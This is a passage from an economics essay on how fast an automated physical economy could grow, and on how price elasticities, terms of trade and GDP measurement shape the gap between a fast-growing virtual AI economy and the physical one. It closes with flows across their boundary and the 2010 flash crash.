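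In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 5 per cent of output today to 20 per cent, and machinery from 1 to 17 per cent. Robot factories would account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Most of the work of doubling such an economy would be in ordinary heavy industry.

### Mines, building sites and savings

Rapid growth would force miners to dig poorer ores, which takes more equipment per tonne. For metals, Binder estimates that this would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, the rate would fall to 0.58, and building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that ran entirely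 on electricity could grow at 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, at the costs projected for 2030. The solar estimate is probably too high, because it includes only four hours of storage, which is too little to last a night.

Construction time also slows growth. Suppose that in the one-good economy, each new factory starts producing two years after it has received all its inputs. Growth falls from 0.8 to about 0.35 per year, and the doubling time rises from ten months to two years. Most large factories take one or two years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. Because materials arrive throughout construction, the average delay between their delivery and the factory's completion is about half the building time. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

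People would also consume part of the output. Economists often treat the choice between consuming and investing as a problem for an imaginary planner, who weighs enjoyment now against more enjoyment later. In the standard solution, named after Frank Ramsey, the economy grows at

(*r* − *ρ*) ÷ *η*

where *r* is the greatest possible growth rate, *ρ* is the planner's impatience and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With *ρ* at 10 per cent and *η* at 1.5, a greatest possible rate of 0.59 becomes 0.33, close to Binder's own result in the table.

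| Each row adds one more limit | Growth rate, plants running day and night | Doubling time | Doubling time at present hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 14 months |
| Cost of robots and compute | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 months | 16 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months | 18 months |
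| Consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 36 months |

The third row assumes a milder change than a complete switch to solar or nuclear power, which would cut the rate to about 0.5 even before delays or consumption. A cleaner economy would therefore take longer to double than the last two rows show. The consumption row is the least certain because nobody knows how much a society in this position would save. Binder expects rivalry to keep saving high. If one country reinvested everything and grew at 0.8 while an equal rival reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's output after two years.

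### Getting there from today's economy

The United States makes far too few machines and metals, relative to consumer goods and services, to grow at these rates immediately. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates the fastest route from the present mix of 71 broader industries to the best one, without letting anyone's consumption fall. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Every industry needs energy, so Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

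With plants running day and night and no construction delays, energy output takes 2.4 years to double. With realistic delays and savings rates, it takes four to five years. The second doubling comes much faster. For example, if the economy saves half its output and construction delays average half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

Saving more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't speed up the change, because the factories that make capital goods can't absorb the extra investment. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment would bring the first doubling forward by only a few months, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the materials. People are already using most of this capital, and houses are poorly suited to use as factories.

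A simpler calculation in the same essay assumes that society mostly carries on as before, but investors divert a fixed share of national income into a separate, fully automated set of factories that reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13 per cent, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1 per cent, doubling still takes only about twelve years, because compound growth soon matters more than the size of the first investment.

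### Faster methods

Firms chose the production methods of 2017 when workers were expensive and machines had decades to pay for themselves. The third part of the series examines what would happen if firms chose again with cheap robot labour, using only methods that someone has already used. An economy without human workers needs no office buildings, canteens or driver's cabs. Removing these raises the growth rate to 0.88, even after accounting for construction delays, and Binder is more confident of this step than of the others. Managing every plant as well as the best ones adds a little. Building less durable machines adds more, because making them last 30 years wastes steel in an economy that doubles every year.

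Returning to older production methods would also speed up growth. By Binder's calculation, the American economy's von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947 because firms kept replacing workers with machinery. This made each worker more productive but required more capital per tonne of steel. If robots are cheap, a labour-intensive mill from 1947 would allow faster growth than a modern one. Together these changes give a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

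Construction delays limit how much such improvements can raise growth. In the one-good economy without delays, doubling what each factory makes raises growth from 0.8 to 1.7. If every new factory takes two years to come into use, the same improvement raises growth only from 0.35 to 0.53.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, reaches a similar starting point by simpler means. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their factories and machines each year, so they could copy their own capital in about two years, or perhaps one if AI ran the plants day and night. A second method estimates how soon a robot would earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would take five months. Forethought lengthens this to a year or two because rapid growth would require new factories as well as new robots. It then shortens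 the estimate to about a year because AI would also take over the thinking involved in making robots. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. That method also covers only manufacturing, so it omits power stations, which grow slowest in the input-output model. Forethought expects AI to raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over, by instructing human workers and reorganising firms. That estimate includes a threefold gain from better-run firms, which looks high given the American plant data that Binder uses. In those data, the plant at the 90th percentile produces only about 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs.

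Forethought expects growth to speed up after the first doublings, as robot makers learn from experience. Across the economy, costs have halved for roughly every three doublings of production. If robots followed that pattern and began by doubling once a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The stock of robots would be 512 times its original size in just over five years. Forethought looks to biology for an eventual limit, since rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days.

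The fourth part of Binder's series looks for a limit in physics instead. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to make it, and this limits how fast an economy running on that source can grow. Today's solar panels have a payback time of about a year. Binder designs a much lighter system, with thin plastic film rolled out on the ground, iron batteries and aluminium power lines, all made to last one year. Its payback time would be about ten days. After allowing for factories and transport, Binder finds that the energy supply could double in between ten days and a month. However, no company yet makes the type of solar cell used in the film at scale, and energy is only one of the limits. With present methods, free energy would raise the whole economy's rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit it.

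### Could the economy double every month?

Hanson's forecast that an economy of brain emulations would double every few weeks rests partly on history. In IEEE Spectrum, he divides human history into eras of steady growth. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, farming societies doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each change of era made growth 60 to 250 times faster. If another change followed the pattern, Hanson writes, the economy would double in a week to a month. His own figures give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

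Two changes of era are very little evidence for a law, and the better-documented one may be misleading. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, notes that British income per person grew by about 0.07 per cent a year between 1252 and 1652, and by about 1.02 per cent a year from 1850 to 1913. Growth became 15 times faster, but the earlier rate was so low that single years with ten times the average growth were already fairly common. Such years are much rarer now. Clancy therefore measures the acceleration against the normal year-to-year variation in growth. By that measure, an equally unusual change today would take growth in the richest economies to about 2.8 per cent a year.

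Hanson's second argument doesn't depend on history. Factories can make machine workers much faster than families can raise and educate human ones. The price of computing also falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of a machine worker would fall at that pace. Wider use of computers would also speed up their improvement. Binder's tables quantify the first of these points. The other two assume continuing technical progress, which Binder leaves out.

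The economist Bryan Caplan rejected Hanson's forecast in a 2016 Econlib post. He wrote that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks would prevent the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month, and that Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence his forecast needed. Caplan didn't identify a particular bottleneck. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked which part of the infrastructure could never double in a year, however advanced technology became. Another reader argued that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and space with a network connection, all of which could plausibly double every month.

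Binder's series supplies much of the evidence for yearly doubling that was missing in 2016, if machines can do all the work. The case for monthly doubling remains much weaker. Doubling every month requires a growth rate of 8.3 a year, at least four times the highest rate that Binder gets from any methods used so far. Only new technology could make growth that fast, and the energy calculation shows at most that the power supply need not prevent such growth.

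### Which disputes are about technology?

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder argues that they disagree with him about technology, since growth would be slow only if full automation never came. He is right about some of these disputes. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks that machines can't do, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, soon limit the gains from better machines. On this evidence, an AI that did most jobs superbly and a few not at all would have a limited effect.

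Binder replies that people freed from the automated tasks could take on the others. If people had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. But a 20-fold increase is only a little more than four doublings, and the estimate assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants, can do whatever tasks remain. Binder expects AI to have mastered the last tasks by then.

Binder's tables include semiconductor factories, but they treat any industry as able to grow whenever it receives more of its usual inputs. Advanced chips depend on a long supply chain with very specialised equipment, and current shortages of memory and packaging show how slowly that chain can respond to more spending. Binder accepts that chips and robots might constrain growth more than energy does, and that their limits are harder to work out from basic physics. Chips are a small share of total output,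 which is reassuring about their cost but is little guide to how quickly anyone could build the factories.

Other objections are economic. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding, and they show that an ordinary textbook model can produce an economy that doubles every year. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. For double-digit growth, they argue, five things must all happen:

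- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Binder assumes the first condition but does not need the fifth, because the economy he models grows with fixed technology. The second condition is the subject of a real economic disagreement, although part of it is about what to measure. If people spend most of their income on live music and human nurses, GDP may grow slowly while the output of steel and houses doubles every year. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. The third condition raises the separate question of whether growth needs human buyers.

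More of the disagreement is about timing than either side's headline claim suggests. Moll and Imas are forecasting the next 10 to 15 years, while Binder's estimate starts when machines can do all the work, whenever that may be. Even then, a first doubling in four to five years means average growth of 15 to 19 per cent a year, with the slowest years at the beginning. Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. Someone could therefore accept all of Binder's calculations and still reasonably take their side of the bet.

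Other critics challenge theories that Binder doesn't use. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three possible causes of explosive growth: an AI workforce that restores increasing returns to scale, how fast that workforce could expand, and a burst of output from automating many tasks quickly. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* questions the theory behind such forecasts, in which a growing economy produces the ideas that make it grow faster. It accepts that AI will speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than they predict. Its doubts about that theory matter for Hanson's monthly doubling and Forethought's later stages, but much less for yearly doubling, which needs no new ideas once robots can do the work.

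Governments could also slow growth by forbidding automated factories, or voters might prefer a slower life. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because a single permissive country could become vastly richer within a few years. The calculation with 0.1 per cent of national income supports him, since even a small exception could outgrow everything else in a little over a decade. But the exception could only grow this fast if it could get chips. If only a few factories can make them, the governments that control those factories could slow growth everywhere else.

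### How far apart would the two economies be?

The next table compares these physical rates with the growth of American AI GDP in 2023–25, when it doubled every two and a half months in real terms.

| Physical economy | Doubling time | Virtual economy doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 23 years | 110 times as fast |
| First doubling after full automation | 4 to 5 years | about 20 times as fast |
| Later, with some consumption | 26 months | 10 times as fast |
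| Later, with all output reinvested | 14 months | 6 times as fast |

The comparison is uneven because the virtual figure counts better AI as more output, while Binder's counts more of the same goods. The virtual economy might also grow faster after full automation than it does now. But if its algorithms stopped improving, it would double only as fast as its compute. At the recent rate, that is every seven months, twice as fast as the physical economy in the bottom row.

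Even that smaller gap would require chips to keep improving or data centres to keep taking a larger share of what factories make, and that share can't rise forever. In an economy growing at its von Neumann rate, every industry doubles in the same time, including the industries that make chips and power stations. If virtual and physical technology were both fixed, the two economies would therefore double together. A lasting gap would require virtual technology to improve faster than physical technology.

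## What happens to prices when one economy outgrows the other?

If virtual technology keeps improving faster than physical technology, virtual services become ever more plentiful compared with food, steel and houses. Their relative price has to fall, or nobody would buy the extra services. How far it falls determines whether the virtual economy's share of total spending grows or shrinks.

The effect on prices depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which measures how readily buyers switch between two goods. If virtual services become 1 per cent cheaper relative to physical goods, buyers increase the ratio of virtual services to physical goods they buy by *s* per cent. A haulage firm that can get twice as much route planning still needs lorries, so planning and lorries are complements, with *s* below one. A publisher that can buy good machine translation may stop hiring translators,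 so machine translation and human translators are substitutes, with *s* above one.

It follows that sellers who want buyers to take 1 per cent more must cut the relative price by 1/*s* per cent. So if virtual output grows at rate *v* and physical output at rate *p*, the relative price of virtual services falls at the rate

(*v* − *p*) ÷ *s*

Spending is price times quantity, so spending on virtual services relative to physical goods changes at the rate

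(*v* − *p*) × (*s* − 1) ÷ *s*

Both formulas use continuously compounded rates. The table shows what happens each time virtual output doubles relative to physical output.

| Elasticity *s* | Relative price of virtual services | Relative spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | falls 75% | halves |
| 1 | falls 50% | unchanged |
| 2 (substitutes) | falls 29% | rises 41% |

Suppose people spend $100 on virtual services and $400 on physical goods. If *s* is 0.5 and the supply of virtual services doubles, people buy twice as much at a quarter of the price, so their spending on virtual services falls to $50.

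Repeated doublings magnify the difference. At the recent growth rate of American AI GDP, ten doublings would take about two years. With *s* at 0.5, the relative price would fall to a millionth of its initial level, and relative spending to about a thousandth. With *s* at 2, the price would fall to about a thirtieth, and relative spending would rise 32-fold.

### Slow sectors and total growth

An economy's real growth rate is an average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose virtual services start with a fifth of all spending, physical output grows by 3 per cent a year, and virtual output grows by 106 per cent a year, so that it doubles relative to physical output every year.

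| Growth rate of total output | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.5 | 18% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| *s* = 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| *s* = 2 | 18% | 55% | 91% |

Virtual output grows equally fast in every row. But in the top row, its share of spending drops from 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent within five years, and after that its growth adds little to total growth. In the bottom row, its share reaches 89 per cent after ten years, and total growth approaches the virtual rate.

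The top row shows a version of the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to play as it did two centuries ago. But the musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen, or they would find other work. So concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep going to them, a larger share of spending goes to the part of the economy where productivity grows slowest.

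Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to AI and suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Erdil and Besiroglu note in their review that this model can produce nearly complete automation with limited growth. The weak links Jones and Tonetti found in production limit growth in much the same way.

Cost disease doesn't make anyone poorer. People in the top row have all the physical goods that people in the bottom row have, and just as many virtual services. Growth slows because they place little value on additional virtual services.

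The table takes the growth of virtual output as given, but falling sales would eventually affect that growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts from productivity instead and lets workers and capital move between industries. If productivity grows 10 per cent a year faster in one industry than in another, its relative price falls by 10 per cent a year and its relative output rises by *s* times 10 per cent. With *s* at 0.5, relative output rises only half as fast as relative productivity, because workers and capital leave the industry as people spend less on it. A virtual economy in that position could afford fewer chips. Better algorithms would still raise its output, but it would lose much of the growth that comes from adding compute.

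### Which row do information goods belong in?

Nordhaus calls the opposite of cost disease "cost euphoria", in which spending moves towards the industries that improve fastest. To find out which was happening, he compared changes in relative prices with changes in spending for up to 90 categories of American consumption from 1929 onwards. If goods are mostly complements, categories that become relatively cheaper should lose spending.

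On the whole, spending fell in industries whose relative prices fell. When Nordhaus pooled several shorter periods, a 10 per cent fall in relative price went with a fall of about 2 per cent in spending, which implies an elasticity of about 0.8. For 1990 to 2013 the elasticity was nearly 1.2, which implies that spending rose as prices fell, but that result could easily be chance. The effect on growth was tiny in any case. In a set of well-measured industries that make up about a third of the economy, the shift of spending towards slow industries reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and almost all of that came from petrol.

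Information goods did somewhat better than average. As a group, the six categories that Nordhaus examined became cheaper and took a larger share of spending in every period. Internet access and computers gained share, while photographic and video equipment lost share despite falling prices. The data for computers fit an elasticity of about 1.25. Their relative price fell by about 10 per cent a year in the decade after 2000, and their share of consumption rose from 2 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. A shift of that size would raise the growth rate of total consumption by only 0.06 percentage points over the decade.

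A single elasticity may not describe such goods correctly. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, argued on Epoch AI's podcast that a product's share of spending typically rises and then falls. A new product is expensive and few people own one. As it gets cheaper, sales rise faster than the price falls. Later, most people have as much as they want, and further price cuts mainly reduce what they spend. Internet access was at the early stage for much of the period Nordhaus studied, and photographic equipment was probably at the late stage.

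Trammell concludes from this pattern that measured growth could stay modest for a while even as the world changed radically. If machines could make everything, people would keep shifting their spending from goods that had become nearly free to newer ones that were still scarce. However, he doubts that this shift would keep growth near today's rate indefinitely.

Consumer spending is also only part of the evidence, because firms buy AI services to make other things. For firms, it matters whether information technology can replace labour in production. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 between labour and information capital, and capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth rises slowly for decades and then explodes after about 70 years. By then, almost all income goes to the owners of capital, but wages are also rising extremely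 fast.

Such an economy should show a rising share of income going to capital. In the United States, that share had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, which is mild evidence for substitution. Growth in the simulation passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share reaches 80 per cent, but at that pace the American share would not get there until around 2100. Housing and measurement problems may explain part of the rise. None of the other tests showed growth accelerating, and Nordhaus concluded that an economic singularity was not near.

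Trammell has since updated these tests and told Epoch AI that they still show no sign of a takeoff. He points out that they may give little warning, since they would detect one only once it had reached the wider economy. He therefore also looked at a possible early sign, the share of semiconductor spending that goes to workers anywhere in the supply chain. That share should fall towards zero if machines were taking over chip production, but it has stayed at about half.

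### When a country's exports get cheaper

On Korinek and McKelvey's AI island, the same price changes alter the terms of trade, which are the quantity of imports that one unit of the island's exports will buy. The terms worsen whenever the AI services the island sells become relatively cheaper. If the island had to pay for all its imports by exporting, the spending column in the first table would show how its imports changed relative to physical output. This ratio would halve with *s* at 0.5 and rise by 41 per cent with *s* at 2.

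In 1958 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati showed that a country can produce more and end up poorer, which he called immiserizing growth. Suppose a country grows most of the world's coffee and earns $20 billion by exporting 100 million bags at $200 each. New plantations then double the harvest. Coffee drinkers want only a little more coffee, so the price has to fall to $80 before they will buy it all. The country now earns $16 billion and can import less than before. A small producer wouldn't have this problem, because its harvest is too small to move the world price.

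Korinek and McKelvey compare the AI sector to such a country because collapsing prices offset huge increases in the quantity and quality of its output. The resemblance is only partial, because the island's revenue rose, whereas Bhagwati's country earns less. Each year, a unit of AI services bought only about a sixteenth as much electricity as the year before, but the island sold more than enough additional services to make up for it. Korinek and McKelvey add that the terms of trade may fall less sharply in future, since compute is getting more expensive and businesses are quickly adopting AI coding tools.

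The island's exports don't yet pay for all its imports either. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that it sold about $164 billion of AI services in 2025. That is less than half of what the five big technology companies invested that year, although some of their data centres are outside the United States. Lenders, shareholders and the companies' older businesses cover the gap, much as foreign investors cover a developing country's trade deficit. As long as they are willing to do so, cheaper exports need not slow the island's growth.

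Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, model what could happen once a fast-growing economy has to pay for its imports with exports. Each country in the model makes its own kinds of goods using only capital, and it can keep reinvesting forever without that capital becoming less productive. In isolation, a country that saved more would grow permanently faster than the others.

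Trade keeps countries' growth rates from diverging permanently. When a country invests faster than the rest, it produces more of its exports and their price falls, so new factories there earn less and investment slows. Other countries pay less for those exports and see more demand for their own, which makes investing there more attractive. Even a small amount of trade eventually brings every country to the same growth rate, though countries that save more stay richer. Acemoglu and Ventura assume that the price elasticity of demand for a country's exports is above one, which rules out immiserizing growth, where growth lowers a country's export prices so much that it ends up poorer.

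Acemoglu and Ventura found that countries that grew faster between 1965 and 1985 did not have noticeably worse terms of trade. The effect of growth on prices is hard to measure because a country can grow by building more of the same factories, which lowers its export prices, or by inventing products that foreigners want, which can raise them. To isolate the first kind of growth, they looked at countries that started out poor for their levels of schooling and health, which tend to grow quickly as they build up the capital they lack. Each extra percentage point of this catch-up growth went with a fall of about 0.6 points in the terms of trade, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6.

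That number measures how easily buyers switch between countries' goods, such as German and Japanese cars. It is a poor guide to how easily they would switch between AI services and steel, which are much less alike. The mechanism is more applicable to a virtual economy. If the economy grows by buying more chips, falling prices reduce what each new chip earns, and investors will eventually buy fewer of them.

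Falling prices would have a harder time stopping growth that comes from better algorithms, because they would restrain it only by making research less profitable. Acemoglu and Ventura also assume that no country's technology keeps pulling ahead of the others', but AI technology has kept pulling ahead. Trade may therefore bring the growth of compute into line with the physical economy while leaving a gap in output.

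### The elasticity that the AI figures seem to give

Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2023 to 2025 contain everything needed to work out *s*, if the only reason people bought more AI services was that the price fell. Revenue from AI services grew about 2.4-fold a year, and their quality-adjusted output about 39-fold. The rest of the American economy grew by roughly 5 per cent a year in money and 2.5 per cent in volume. Relative spending therefore rose about 2.3-fold a year and relative output about 38-fold, and the spending formula gives

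(*s* − 1) ÷ *s* = ln 2.3 ÷ ln 38 ≈ 0.23

so *s* is about 1.3. The same sum for the whole of AI GDP, which includes training, gives about 1.35.

This would make AI services mild substitutes for everything else, but it isn't an estimate of the elasticity, because demand was changing too. ChatGPT was about a month old at the start of 2023. Many customers in 2025 were paying for abilities that no earlier model had, or had only recently found a use for AI. Some of them would have bought more even at the old prices. The next table shows how much this change in demand matters.

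| How much relative demand would have grown each year at unchanged relative prices | Implied *s* |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.2 |
| 2-fold | 1.05 |
| 3-fold | 0.9 |
| 5-fold | 0.7 |

In a new market, demand could quite possibly have grown more than 2.3-fold a year without any price cuts, which would make AI services complements. The revenue and quality figures behind the calculation are also uncertain. If real output grew only a quarter as much each year as Korinek and McKelvey think, the top row would show 1.6 instead of 1.3.

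A proper estimate needs price differences unrelated to changes in demand. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, come closer by comparing companies that sell access to the same open model at different prices. They find short-run elasticities just above one and see limited scope for a "Jevons paradox", in which total spending on a resource rises when it gets cheaper. Buyers can switch between two sellers of an identical model much more easily than they can replace physical goods with AI, so the short-run elasticity for AI services as a whole is probably below one. It could be higher over several years, as firms reorganise their work around cheap AI.

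The elasticity is also likely to change as AI improves, because the physical economy contains both human work and material goods. AI services can replace much of the thinking that people are paid to do, but they can't replace food or housing. *S* could therefore be above one while AI takes over office work, then fall below one when most of what remains is food, buildings and machinery.

Suppose *s* is 2 for the first five doublings of relative output and 0.5 for the next five. AI's share of the economy would rise from its 2025 level of about 0.8 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, then fall to about 0.15 per cent, even though AI's output never stops growing. The peak would be far higher if the first phase lasted longer.

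### Why GDP hardly shows it

These price changes largely explain why an AI sector that grows 27-fold a year in real terms has so little visible effect on GDP. People still spend little on AI compared with everything else, and falling prices keep that spending from growing as fast as output. Most AI services are also intermediate goods, which GDP doesn't show separately. Free chatbots add no sales, but Korinek and McKelvey count them because they measure the compute used instead of what customers pay.

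Official price indexes may also hide some growth, because they rarely record price falls as steep as those in AI. Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper limit on this hidden growth. If every improvement in AI services passed straight into the goods and services that people buy, American real GDP would have grown about 2 percentage points faster in 2024 and 4 points faster in 2025.

Even this upper bound depends on which year's prices the statisticians use. AI GDP was about a third of 1 per cent of American GDP in 2024. At that year's prices, its real growth in 2025 would add about 9 percentage points to GDP growth. At 2025 prices, when the same output was worth less than a tenth as much, it would add less than 1 percentage point. The standard method averages the two, which works well when prices change by a few per cent a year but looks rather arbitrary when they fall this fast.

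Measured growth also depends on the order in which products improve. Trammell gave Epoch AI the example of two American histories that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone appears in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Their official real growth rates could differ greatly, because each product's growth is weighted by how much people were spending on it at the time.

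The history of computer chips gives some support to the view that GDP misses little. For decades, each generation of chips was far cheaper for its performance than the last, and chips' share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable, roughly as the two-good model predicts when *s* is close to one. Korinek and McKelvey cite research showing that official indexes understated how quickly chip prices fell. Economists later looked for growth in computing and the internet that the statistics had missed. They found some, but too little to explain why productivity growth had slowed.

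Korinek and McKelvey accept those findings but doubt that they will hold for AI. Better chips and free websites mostly helped people do things, so people's time limited the gains, whereas AI could replace the people. Buyers might then compare the price of AI with a worker's wage rather than with the price of last year's model, as they do today. If so, Korinek and McKelvey think AI prices could fall more slowly or even rise, and previously hidden growth could suddenly appear in GDP.

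That would probably require a shortage of compute. If firms could buy as many chips as they wanted, competition between AI companies would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of running the models, however much the people it replaced had earned.

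## What crosses the boundary between the two economies, and how?

The virtual economy buys electricity, chips, buildings and human labour from the physical economy, and sells it services, software and designs. Data, scientific results and financial panics can also cross the boundary, often without anyone paying for them, so trade figures capture only part of the leakage.

### What goes in and what comes out

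American AI used about $12 billion of electricity in 2025, by Korinek and McKelvey's estimates. Their assumption about engineers' pay implies about another $11 billion for the people who build and run AI services. Labour also includes the technicians who replace failed parts and the people who label images or check answers for training.

Models learn from text, pictures and measurements that come from the physical economy. Some of this data has a price, but AI companies copied much of it from public web pages without paying.

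Money enters the virtual economy as payment for services and as investment. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) cites a Stanford University index that put global corporate AI investment at $252 billion in 2024. The paper treats this figure as a broad sign of where capital is going, because it doesn't directly measure new productive capacity. Much of the money soon leaves to pay builders and chip makers.

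The largest flow out of the virtual economy is services, which brought in about $164 billion for American AI in 2025. The virtual economy also supplies software, designs and scientific results, and can instruct robots. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a robot that is offered payment for its time and energy to do a nearby job. Before accepting, it buys advice from an online agent that has information on where other robots are and can assess whether the price is fair. The virtual economy's profits go to the owners of the models and data centres.

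These flows differ in how long their effects last.

| Flow | Direction | If it stopped tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | In | Virtual production would stop almost at once |
| Chips and buildings | In | Production would continue until they wore out |
| Human labour | In | Faults would build up and repairs would stop |
| Data | In | Existing models would work but become out of date |
| Investment | In | Most construction would stop |
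| Services, such as a chatbot's answers | Out | Customers would lose them at once |
| Software, designs and scientific results | Out | Customers would keep what they had |
| Instructions to robots | Out | Robots would stop or repeat stored programs |
| Profits | Out | Owners would lose income |

### Services that run out and knowledge that doesn't

An hour of inference on a particular chip can do a limited amount of work, and a customer who needs more has to buy another hour. A drug design can be used by any number of factories at once without wearing out. infoDev, a World Bank programme, explains in its *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy* (2011) that the first copy of such a good may take a lot of effort and investment, while further copies cost almost nothing.

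Suppose a company spends $1 million on inference to answer its customers' questions. Next year it will have to spend about the same again. If it instead spends the $1 million on designing a water pump that uses $1,000 less electricity a year, the benefit depends on how many pumps use the design. Ten pumps would save $10,000 a year, and 100,000 would save $100 million. The virtual economy's sales are $1 million in every case, so sales are a poor measure of how much knowledge crosses the boundary, or of what it is worth to the people who use it.

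Owners can restrict copying. The publisher of an online game could duplicate a magic sword at no cost, but keeps it scarce so that players will value it. infoDev notes that music and film companies similarly use software to block copying. A patent restricts copying of a drug design for a limited time. It rewards whoever paid for the research, but it also raises the price, so fewer people can use the result. How much knowledge leaks out of the virtual economy therefore depends partly on law.

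### From a drug design to a pill

Suppose agents design a molecule that should slow a kidney disease. The table lists the steps from design to pharmacy, with round figures for how long each might take.

| Step | What agents can supply | What the physical economy must supply | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The molecule and predictions of its effects | Data from earlier experiments | 1 month |
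| Laboratory tests | A choice of experiments and an analysis of results | Chemicals, cells, animals, and technicians or robots | 18 months |
| Trials in people | A trial plan and an analysis of results | Patients, doctors, clinics and trial batches of the drug | 5 years |
| Approval | The application | Officials who read it and decide | 1 year |
| Production | A factory layout and control software | A factory, raw materials and inspectors | 1 year |

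The process takes about eight and a half years, of which design takes only one month. Information also goes back across the boundary at each step. Laboratory results may lead the agents to change the molecule, and the trials produce data that computing could not have supplied. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that experiments in automated science generally use materials and energy, that some need people's time and consent, and that the necessary instruments or data may belong to another organisation that wants payment.

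Better drug designs could still help a great deal by failing less often. If they raise the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to one in five, trials with the same clinics and patients would produce twice as many medicines. After approval, any factory with permission can copy the formula, but every pill still takes ingredients and machine time, and a million patients who take one a day need 365 million pills a year.

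Knowledge generally takes effect fastest when it improves the use of existing machines, and much more slowly when someone has to build new ones or test the result on people. A better program for planning delivery routes can reach a whole fleet of lorries overnight, because the lorries already exist. New settings for a cement kiln might need a few days of cautious testing.

### Accidental or planned, open or sealed

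Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by their origin and their permeability. An agent economy may arise by accident as people adopt the technology, or somebody may design it for a purpose. Its permeability is how far events on one side of the boundary can affect the other.

| | Permeable boundary | Sealed boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental origin** | Agents spread through ordinary markets | Agents trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is impractical |
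| **Deliberate design** | Agents trade under rules that control their dealings with people | Developers test agents in an isolated market before release |

They expect the top-left case unless somebody intervenes. Agents are useful because they deal with people and ordinary businesses, which pay in ordinary money, so any valuable agent economy will have openings in its boundary. Nobody controls all of these openings. If one bank requires a person to approve every payment by an agent, customers who find this tiresome can switch to a bank that doesn't. Keeping the boundary tight would require many companies and governments to act together, and each would have a reason to make exceptions.

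This argument is convincing about money and services, but permeability is several properties, and a single scale hides the differences between them. A government could forbid agents to hold bank accounts and still let their drug designs leave the virtual economy. An agent market with no connection to any bank would still compete with households for electricity. Tomašev and colleagues focus mostly on financial links, which can transmit a crisis within seconds.

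### How a shock could spread

Their main example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes while automated programs traded at high speed. They say the programs triggered the crash. Hadfield and Koh, who put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, say more cautiously that the programs probably made it worse. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, so the crash did little damage outside the stock market. The crash shows that automated markets can fail faster than people can react, but it is weak evidence that such a failure would spread to factories and shops.

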